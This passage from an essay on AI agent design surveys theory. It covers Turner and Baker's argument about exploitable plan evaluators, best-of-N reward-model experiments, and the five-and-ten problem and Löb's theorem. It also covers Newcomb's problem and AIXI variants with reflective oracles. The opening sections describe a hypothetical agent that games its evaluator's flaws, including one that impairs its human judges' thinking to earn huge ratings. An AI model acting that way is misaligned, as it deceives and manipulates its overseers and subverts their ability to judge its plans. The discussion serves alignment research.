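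Turner and Baker use several evaluators to show how errors in evaluating plans might be exploited. One measures how many diamonds will exist in 100 years, and a plan could satisfy it by ensuring that there are many diamonds at that moment, but not for long. Another is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan and then write down how many diamonds it would yield. They argue that human minds are not secure, so some sequence of actions would impair the judges' thinking and lead them to write down a huge number. The judges may exist only as a calculation inside the agent, so it doesn't have to tamper with anything. It only has to find the input that gives the highest output.

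The parable of two children shows how this problem differs from ordinary misjudgement. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, he comes to care only about how she would rate his behaviour. He imagines her reaction to each plan he can think of and picks the one with the highest rating. For a while he is a model pupil. Then he notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans that put him near the teacher get slightly better ratings than they should. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. As he grows cleverer, he finds stranger flaws. Perhaps scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, when a good day's work gets an 8 or a 9.

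In the other version, he comes to care about working hard and behaving well. He still makes plans, and he can still be wrong about them, but he has no reason to go looking for the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work. Greater intelligence makes him better at what his mother wanted, whereas in the first version it makes him better at finding her mistakes. (How a mind like his could choose without maximising some rating of its own is a separate question, which needs an account of learned habits and values.)

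Turner and Baker don't prove that every evaluator must have exploitable flaws. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else has none. Turner has conceded this, but replies that such an evaluator helps only when the designer already knows which plan to carry out. His claim is about evaluators that have to recognise good plans their designers couldn't have come up with. Capping the ratings, say at 10, would limit the size of any error, but Turner and Baker expect that many bad plans would also reach 10. The argument is strong against an agent that searches every possible plan using an evaluator that somebody trained or wrote down. It gets weaker as the search gets smaller, as they acknowledge. Someone who is choosing between three research projects, and is grumpy while considering one of them, may pick the wrong project but is unlikely to come to serious harm.

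An obvious reply is to make the evaluator harder to fool. In the discussion of the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that charitable funders constantly receive proposals written to impress them. They try to improve their assessments, and nobody concludes that grant-making is doomed. In the place of the 5,000-year judges, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his tools, and if he still didn't feel safe, he would return an error message without looking at the plan. Turner answered that funders have to live with applicants who want to impress them, but that a designer starting from scratch would be foolish to build such an applicant into the machine. One part of the system would be working to deceive another, which would have to spend its effort trying not to be deceived.

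Experiments suggest that hardening helps against a limited search. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-*N*, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent by *N* = 512. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. This network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the answer's score. With this change, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and fell only to 81.1 per cent.

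The same penalty worked less well on a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, where the second network had no training. Accuracy fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 without the penalty, and from 18.5 to 11.0 with it. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked much better than either, with accuracy falling only from 22.9 per cent to 22.1. When an evaluator is that unreliable, it may be best to ignore it. Yu and colleagues tested at most 512 answers to each question, and a longer search might exploit errors in the second network, which is itself an evaluator.

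A filter that relies on the evaluator's own predictions has a more basic weakness, because it fails when those predictions are wrong. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. They applied it to a fixed set of decisions made with the misplaced objects and varied the number of candidates. The rule let through an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates, each time because the simulator had wrongly predicted that the movement was safe. More candidates gave the robot more chances to find a movement that looked safe and effective but was unsafe. Favouring the top scorer less strongly over other high scorers reduced the harm from some kinds of error, though that means giving up strict maximisation.

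Another reader objected that Turner and Baker seemed to be avoiding the problem. Telling people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would be fine, the reader argued, if such searches were useless or if everybody could be persuaded to do without them. Otherwise, somebody has to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the dangers. Turner replied that he has nothing against planning, but objects to making a high rating the agent's only aim and to searching the whole space of plans. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that finding a good one depends mostly on the habits of thought that bring those three to mind.

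Wei Dai doubted that a narrower search is as safe as this suggests. People don't search all plans either, yet they invent cults and mad ideologies, and he thinks many of these come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society would presumably have to search about as much as a society does, and might run into as many ideas that fool it. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said the point had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. Neither had an estimate of how often a modest search goes wrong this way, which probably depends on where the few plans an agent considers come from.

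## Can an agent inside the world work out what each of its actions would lead to?

A plan's true value, which an evaluator exceeds when it overrates the plan, depends on what would happen if the agent carried the plan out. The meaning of "would happen" is clear for an agent outside its world but much less clear for one that is part of it, because that agent will carry out only one plan, and which one it carries out is itself a fact about the world.

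### Alexei and Emmy

Argmax needs a function that turns every action into a score. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei has such a function, because his game turns any sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Emmy has no function from her actions to their results, and her choice is itself one of the things that happen in her world.

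They list four features of embedded agents like Emmy:

- They have no well-defined inputs and outputs.
- They are smaller than their world, so they can't hold a complete model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

These features are closely connected. Emmy can change how she thinks because she is made of parts that she can alter. A world much bigger than she is may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear what counts as her output. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a real case in which it was unclear what counted as an input. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a program that evolves circuits by trial and error. In a simulation it would have produced an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio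 that amplified signals from nearby computers, which nobody would have listed among the program's inputs.

Suppose Emmy's world follows fixed rules, and the rules lead her to fish in the south lake. If she wants to compare this with going north, she has to imagine a world that the rules don't allow. The formula for expected utility runs into the same problem. It uses the probability of each history *h* given each policy π, which by the usual definition is

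$$P(h \mid \pi) = \frac{P(h \text{ and } \pi)}{P(\pi)}$$

If Emmy is certain that she won't follow π, this is 0/0, which is undefined. AIXI avoids the problem because every program it considers takes AIXI's actions as outside input, and so gives a response to any action.

Emmy's problem is more basic than being too slow to find the best plan, because a best plan still exists for a slow agent. "The best plan" has no definite meaning for Emmy until someone explains what her other actions would have led to.

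### Five dollars or ten

The *five-and-ten problem* shows how badly this can go. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a computer program called A. The world is a program called U, which pays out whatever A takes. A has the full text of both programs, and Demski and Garrabrant give it this rule:

An agent A has to choose between $5 and $10. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "If A takes the $5 it gets *x* dollars, and if A takes the $10 it gets *y* dollars", where *x* is more than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

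It seems that no such proof could exist. In fact, if the search is long enough, A finds one and takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns systems of logic that are strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a certain sentence is true *provided that it has a proof*, then the system can prove the sentence outright. If □P means "P has a proof", this is

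$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A formal system cannot, in general, prove in advance that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway.

Now let P be the sentence "If A takes the $5 it gets $5, and if A takes the $10 it gets nothing."

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. A will find this proof, or another with the same effect. Since $5 is more than nothing, A takes the $5.
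3. U pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and A does not take the $10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the text of the two programs, so A's own system of logic can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. A finds it and takes the $5.

(A's search is finite, so the proof must be short enough for A to find. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length takes care of this if the search is long enough.)

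Every step of the proof is valid. A could also prove "If A takes the $10, it gets $10," and both sentences are true because A never takes the $10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which uses the logician's "if" to answer a question about what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that follows advice only if it comes with a valid proof that the recommended action is best. A malicious adviser can still mislead the agent by giving it a proof that is valid but spurious. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger of such proofs. UDT, or updateless decision theory, tells an agent to follow the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything.

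Demski and Garrabrant admit that their rule is slightly rigged, since finding a proof can only make A take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and take the bill that pays more. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But that depends on the world being simple. If someone rewrote U in a more complicated way that paid the same, the genuine proofs would get longer, while the spurious ones would hardly change because they bypass the details of the world. The agent might well then find a spurious proof first.

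### What the repairs cost

One repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, take that action at once. Slepnev (2011) describes such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he shares with Vladimir Nesov. Any such proof would have a false conclusion, so if the agent's logic proves only truths, no such proof exists. This also removes the spurious proofs. If A could prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could combine this with the proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and conclude that it won't take the $10. Since it can't prove that it won't take the $10, it is left with the genuine values and takes the $10.

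The agent has to be sure that no proof exists, however long, so Slepnev gives it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can settle such questions and that no computer could replace. The agent also has to keep itself from knowing what it will choose. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds this unsatisfactory and isn't sure that an agent able to edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule also fits poorly with probabilities, because an agent that takes any action it gives zero probability might just give that action an infinitesimal probability instead.

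Yet Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind need something like the rule. His agents, which also have the oracle, go through a list of possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose A's list starts with $5 for the $5 bill but with $0 for the $10 bill. If there were a proof that A won't take the $10, A would record $0 for the $10 bill and take the $5, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and A takes the $5. The only search order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the payoffs are, starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. Benson-Tilsen treats this as another form of the contrary rule, because the agent would record the highest possible payoff for any action it could prove it won't take.

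Another repair is to have the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the results. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, points out that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. If it believes that the $10 bill pays nothing, it will take the $5 every day and never see any evidence against its belief. If it took the other bill one day in a hundred, it would eventually discover its mistake. After that, taking the $5 one day in a hundred would cost it an average of five cents a day.

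An agent can still misjudge its actions even if it is slightly uncertain about which one it will take. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a worse action, and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The best action then has a probability above zero, so the formula gives it a value. But that value is low, because the agent associates the action with being damaged and needing an expensive reset.

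Deliberate exploration is better, but the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest. Even then, the agent can learn the wrong lesson from random actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an extremely good judge of character. If the applicant steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing appears worthwhile. But if she would steal routinely, the interviewer can see that and won't trust her.

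A designer can also stipulate what the alternatives are. In *causal decision theory*, as Soares and Fallenstein present it, the agent uses a diagram of what causes what. It cuts the links between its action and whatever caused the action, sets the action to each option in turn, and traces the effects. This solves the five-and-ten problem because setting the action to "take the $10" leads to a payment of $10 in the diagram, whatever the agent believes about its own choice.

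But somebody has to decide which part of the diagram is the action. A detailed enough model of a robot contains only transistors and other components, none of which is "the choice". Treating the choice as a single item also leaves out the physical effects of choosing. For example, if some actions take more computation than others, the machine might overheat while choosing one of them.

### Predicting your own choice while you make it

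The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by drawing conclusions about what it will do. Some philosophers think that nobody should have such beliefs while still deciding. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the agent's own acts. One of his reasons is that these probabilities would not affect the choice, since people choose the act they like most, however probable it is.

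His other reason is about betting. The odds at which you will bet on something normally show how likely you think it is. But if someone offers you a bet on your own act, you will take it whenever the prize is big enough to make the act worth doing, so taking the bet doesn't show how likely you think the act is. Wolfgang Spohn accepts that a person can say he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this as a prediction that wearing shorts won't be the best choice then, and says the remark is out of place once the person has to decide.

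In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses betting to argue that predicting your own choice would leave you with nothing to choose. Suppose you prefer the lake to the river, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you go to the lake. You can make sure you win, so you would pay any price up to $10 for the bet. If the price you would pay measures your belief, you must already be certain you will go to the lake. In that case, Levi says, the river is not really an option for you, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

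The argument depends on treating betting prices as a measure of belief even when the bettor controls the result. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replies that prices don't match beliefs in such cases, which doesn't show that the beliefs are impossible. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, goes further, arguing that we can't understand ourselves as agents without beliefs about our own acts. He agrees that being likely to do something is no reason to do it. But beliefs about our own acts are unusual because they help to make themselves true. As you come to think that the lake is better, you become more confident that you will go there, and that confidence is itself evidence that you will. Joyce later added that people who are deliberating may ignore any other evidence about what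 they are likely to do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think most of this disagreement is about words. Joyce calls a growing inclination to go to the lake a belief. His opponents call it an intention, and say the belief comes only once the intention has formed. Both sides agree that this inclination doesn't depend on evidence the way a weather forecast does. Liu and Price seem right about Joyce and Levi, but whether probabilities for acts are any use is also a substantive question.

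*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which probabilities for your own acts do seem to be useful. Shooting King Alfred dead would be worth 10 to you, shooting and missing −10, and doing nothing 0. In your population, 30 per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If your chance of having the lesion is 30 per cent, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so apparently you should shoot. But 75 per cent of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the value of shooting falls to −5 if you are sure you will shoot and rises to 7.5 if you are sure you won't. Joyce argues that you shouldn't act on the value of 4, because it leaves out relevant evidence about yourself. You should keep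 deliberating until your probability of having the lesion settles at 50 per cent, where shooting and doing nothing are equally good.

An embedded agent may not be able to avoid having beliefs about its own actions. In standard probability theory every logical truth has probability 1, so an agent that knows its own program also knows what it will do. It could follow Joyce's advice and ignore this knowledge, but it would still need another way to work out what its alternatives lead to. Spohn prefers a model with a separate set of probabilities for the results of each act, which avoids dividing by zero. That solves the problem for a theorist, who can write those probabilities down, but Emmy can't start from them because she lacks a way to get from each act to its results.

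### A world that runs the agent twice

Even people who know everything about a situation can disagree about what an action would lead to. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box always contains $1,000. A second box contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. You can take the second box alone or both boxes. Slepnev writes this as a short program in which the predictor runs the agent, A, to make its prediction. The program therefore runs A twice, first to determine what goes in the second box and then to choose whether to take one box or both.

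| What the agent assumes about the first run | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| It is fixed, and the second box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It is fixed, and the second box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| It always matches the second run | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory treats the first run as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change the past. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 whatever is in them, and many decision theorists accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that when an agent imagines choosing differently, it should also imagine a change in everything that depends on its decision procedure. The same program can't give two different answers to the same question, so on their view only the last row describes the agent's options, and the agent should take one box. Slepnev's contrary agent also takes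 one box, because the program for the world implies both figures in that row.

The right answer seems to depend on who is choosing and when. Soares and Fallenstein make a point about copies of an agent that also applies here. An engineer who writes the program before the predictor runs it should make it take one box, but an engineer who can secretly rewrite it after the boxes are full should make it take both. The agent is the program itself, so it is in neither position.

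The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 90 per cent of the time whatever the agent does, agents that take one box average $900,000 and agents that take both average $101,000. Taking one box does better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. People can probably predict each other that well by judging character, so the problem can arise between people as well as between machines that run each other's programs.

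Functional decision theory also needs a way to tell what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that an agent could always recognise its own program rewritten in another language. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should have less control over other agents the less similar they are to it, but they don't know how to work out how much less. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfying account of how to reason from an impossible supposition, such as a program giving an answer that it doesn't give. They think the difficulty is technical, because people cope fairly well with knowing that others are predicting them.

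### Why more computing power does not help

A faster computer would let the angler plan for more days, but it can make the agent in the five-and-ten problem do worse. If A searches only briefly, it finds no proof and takes the $10 by default, but a long enough search turns up the spurious proof, and A takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen's agents can settle any question about what is provable, which no computer could do, and they still take the $5 if they check the payoffs in the wrong order.

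Being better at prediction can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and an agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person can't simulate the agent but knows how well it predicts, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9.

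Even with more computing power and all the facts about its world, the agent would still need a rule for what to hold fixed when it imagines doing something else. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is a few lines long, and people who understand every line still disagree about what taking both boxes would lead to.

People have no trouble choosing $10 over $5, however. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks herself what would happen if she took the $5. She might think, absurdly, that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she still takes the $10. The agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the $10, and it costs the agent $5. Demski and Garrabrant don't know why people so reliably avoid this mistake. They also consider the possibility that there are no correct answers about what would have happened, and that the answers only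 look obvious because we stand outside the problem and have already divided it into an agent and everything else. Even then, they say, real agents are doing something that lets them choose sensibly, and nobody has been able to write it down.

Designers usually make this division for the agent. They can treat a fishing robot's motor commands as its actions and everything else as the world, which gives argmax a function to maximize. This is safe as long as the robot's reasoning affects the world only through those commands. That condition fails when the robot meets someone who can predict it, as the would-be security guard does at her interview.

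## Can an agent's model of the world include the agent itself?

To predict how her interview will go, the would-be security guard has to know what the interviewer will think of her, so she needs a model of the world that includes herself. She may not be able to learn this model the way she learns everything else, because the theorems showing that Bayesian agents learn the truth depend on a condition that AIXI does not meet in any world that contains AIXI.

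### The truth has to be on the list

The condition is *realisability*, which means that the agent's hypothesis class, the set of worlds to which it gives some probability, has to include the true one. The angler's class allows only for a full or a barren south lake, so it omits the true world if the lake yields a fish on a random half of her visits. One fish rules out "barren" and one day without a fish rules out "full", so after both, applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero.

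Less extreme hypotheses fail less obviously. Suppose she thinks the chance of a fish is either 40 or 60 per cent, with even odds on which. Each fish multiplies the odds on 60 per cent by 1.5, and each blank day divides them by 1.5. After 100 visits, she could easily have had ten more fish than blanks, or ten fewer, and either would lead her to put odds of more than 50 to 1 on a false hypothesis. The difference between fish and blanks will also keep crossing zero, so she will swing for ever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

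If the truth is in the class, the agent's overall forecast ξ, which blends the hypotheses by their weights, satisfies

$$\xi(x) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

for every history *x*. Here μ is the true world and *w*(μ) is the weight the agent gave it at the start. If that weight is 1/1024, the agent will suffer at most ten bits more surprise over its whole life than someone who knew the truth from the beginning. (An event with probability ½ carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability ¼ carries two.) On such a budget, its mistakes have to die out. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rely on a classic version of this result, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. With probability one, the agent's forecasts of everything still to come converge on the true probabilities, even in a world that never stops changing.

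An agent whose hypotheses are all false still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. The angler's forecasts will never be more than one bit worse in total than those of the better of her two hypotheses. But even the better hypothesis is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover her choices.

### A list that leaves out its owner

An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of it. If Emmy's memory has *n* bits and the rest of her world has *m*, the world can be in 2^(*n*+*m*) states and her memory in only 2^*n*, so she can't have a separate record for each state. A complete model would also have to include her memory, and therefore the model stored in it.

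Even so, Emmy might well have the true laws of her world on her list, because short laws can describe a vast universe, and a program can contain its own full text, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. But to use Bayes' rule, she also needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. She can't always work that out for a world that includes her own thinking, because simulating herself step by step takes at least as long as the thinking itself.

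AIXI has a similar problem, even with unlimited time and memory. Its hypotheses are programs, and a computer that keeps running can approximate the probabilities they give from below, with estimates that only rise. AIXI's own actions are harder to compute. Even for the relaxed version that accepts nearly best actions, the estimates may have to fall as well as rise. So no program on AIXI's list describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that if two AIXIs meet, neither has a hypothesis in which the other exists.

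Adding harder worlds to the list doesn't help, because the best predictor for the longer list is even harder to compute. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same gap appears with any deterministic oracle, however powerful. AIXI*tl*, a finite version of AIXI, doesn't close the gap either, because it spends far more time on each cycle than it allows any of its programs, so none of them has time to run a copy of it.

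### A robot in a radioactive room

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the practical problem with an example from Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning a contaminated room is worth 10 if the robot does what it planned and −20 if the radiation makes it knock over a barrel, which happens half the time. Cleaning a contaminated room is then worth −5 on average, while cleaning a safe room is worth 5.

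AIXI would keep going back to the contaminated room. It learns that knocking over barrels is bad, so it plans not to. Its formula has a maximum at every future step, which amounts to assuming that it will always take the best available action, so it can't represent the fact that in this room it often won't.

AIXI can represent dangers. For example, one of its programs can describe a world in which all rewards stop once an anvil lands on a certain box. But AIXI can't infer this danger from the fact that the box contains the computer choosing its actions, because no program on its list includes that fact.

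Wyeth describes a patch he devised with Hutter, called *hardened AIXI*. The agent recomputes what it would have chosen at each step instead of relying on its record of what it did. The robot then finds that choosing to clean carefully in that room was often followed by a falling barrel, and it can treat this as an ordinary fact about the room. This seems enough for the example, provided that the robot can see what its body does. But the robot still has no hypothesis in which a machine computes its choices.

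### One model for actions and percepts

A more direct repair is to stop treating actions as outside input. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply Solomonoff's scheme to the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations together with rewards), and call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Its actions become evidence about its world, because a program that correctly predicts its last hundred actions gains weight, which also gives more weight to that program's predictions about percepts.

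Wyeth and Hutter test this in about the simplest possible world. Each action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the last action, so the agent only has to learn that the world copies it. Ordinary AIXI does learn this. If the copying program is 20 bits long, the probability AIXI gives to an unbroken run of copies never falls below about one in a million, however long the run. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model keeps giving enough probability to the next percept not being a copy that the probability of an unbroken run falls toward zero.

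The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. An adversary uses the model's own predictions to pick the actions, so that at infinitely many steps the model gives the correct copy a probability well below 1. No program could generate such a sequence of actions, and the model's difficulty in predicting them also makes its predictions of the percepts worse.

This failure is milder than it first appears, because in the long run the missing probability doesn't go to the wrong percept. Some programs stop producing output, so the model's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. *Normalising* the model means scaling them up to total 1. If the model gives 0.6 to the copy, 0.001 to its opposite and the rest to silence, normalising turns the 0.6 into 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a normalised model learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's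 class, whatever the actions are. In the copying world, then, the original model's lasting uncertainty must be almost entirely about whether anything will come next.

Joint AIXI would choose its own actions rather than take the harmful ones the adversary chose. Nobody has shown that it would ever pick a sequence that defeats it, or that it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Nobody knows whether normalisation also works when the environment involves chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't. They would also like a guarantee that learning is fast, as it is for ordinary AIXI.

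### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to make the worlds on the list exactly as hard to compute as the agent. Unlike an ordinary oracle, their *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that can consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?"

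A reflective oracle avoids contradiction when a machine asks about its own output, because it can sometimes answer at random. For example, a machine might ask whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 30 per cent, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, and the answer would also be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time, so the machine outputs 1 exactly 30 per cent of the time. The rules allow random answers when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

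An AIXI agent with a reflective oracle can consider every world that a machine with the same oracle could run. The agent is itself such a machine, so the worlds it can consider include ones that contain it.

This also solves the *grain of truth problem* of game theory, in which players who are learning about one another must each give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Adding the missing strategies by hand may never end, because once player 1's list includes player 2's strategy, player 1's best strategy may change, and player 2's list then lacks the new one. With a reflective oracle, the list already contains the best responses to the strategies on it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers players who know only that their game belongs to some countable class.

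Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could imitate one with guesses that eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than the original AIXI. They still call it "a computationally unbounded model of intelligence", and they don't know how it would treat improvements to itself. The agents also have to share an oracle, and more than one oracle can satisfy the rules. If two machines each output whatever the oracle predicts for the other, one reflective oracle makes both output 1 and another makes both output 0.

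Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can handle the copying world. It learns any computable rule that covers part of what happens, even if no program could generate the rest. The proof compares it with a second predictor that follows the rule where it applies and uses the first predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle guarantees that this second predictor is in the class, so the first can't do much worse than it in the long run. If the rule and some fixed overhead take 100 bits, the expected number of misses by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over an infinite future. The result also holds when the rule involves chance, which is the case that remains open for ordinary normalised predictors.

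This is encouraging for agents smaller than their world, because they can learn one regularity even if none of their hypotheses describes the whole world correctly. But the theorem covers forecasts, not actions, and the predictor still needs the oracle.

### Predicting yourself instead of planning

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt et al., 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI, which has a list of policies it might be following as well as a list of environments it might be in. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will, so it doesn't search a tree of plans. It takes the action with the highest estimate, and by observing itself do this, it learns to predict that it will keep choosing this way. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions.

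The original proof depends heavily on those assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies, but the proof gave no example of such a list. Meulemans and colleagues built one with reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues did so independently. Another assumption concerns actions the agent has never tried. Wyeth calls it inscrutable and thinks it essentially assumes the conclusion.

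He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to get from one island to another and swims very well. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying put 0 and drowning −100. AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will let itself sink, the expected value of jumping is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. So it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

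The same doubt would help in the radioactive room, where the robot really can't count on doing what it plans. Wyeth suspects some trade-off between these cases is unavoidable. He prefers a version with a reflective oracle and a single model of actions and percepts. He offered a proof that this version acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain it will keep choosing the same way, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

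Kim and Lee remove the troublesome assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. They prove a similar result for their own agent, AIQI. It has no model of its environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. That total depends on what AIQI does later, so it must predict its own behavior, which Kim and Lee again make possible with a reflective oracle. If each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, an AIQI that explores once in a thousand steps can eventually come within a tenth of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

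The guarantee for AIQI compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. If a random action drowns the swimmer, no policy could do any better from then on, so the swimmer counts as optimal. The theorem also gives no limit on how long AIQI may take to learn enough.

### Universes instead of environments

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a single list of *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, so the agent's own choices are evidence about other agents. The agent initially gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two agents of the same design usually has a shorter description than one with two unrelated designs. The agent therefore expects from the outset that others will resemble it to some degree.

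Including itself in its model of the world can change what an agent does. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores higher if the other player's choice is fixed. But suppose the agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *p*. Its expected score is then 3*p* if it cooperates and 5 − 4*p* if it defects, so it should cooperate if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Causal decision theorists would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's, as they do in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues favour treating the agent's choice as evidence of what the other player will do, partly because this allows cooperation and partly because current AI models also estimate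 conditional probabilities.

They offer two ways to put the agent on its own list of programs. One extends reflective oracles, and the other is a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that the programs on its list can query. They also require the agent to give every action a nonzero probability. This makes the value of each action well defined, though that value may still not be sensible, as with the cosmic ray.

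Genewein and colleagues say this framework lets an agent model both itself and other agents like it, which AIXI cannot do. That is fair as far as the hypothesis class goes, but the agent still has to weigh every computable universe exactly, and no computer could do that.

### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go much further. Their agent begins as a block of bits in the world, and the world's own rules compute everything that happens to it. It has no separate actions and observations. The best agent is

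$$\pi_1^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the initial block, of at most *l* bits, and π*ₜ* is what the world has turned it into by step *t*. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each change, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ*ₜ* is the weight of step *t*.

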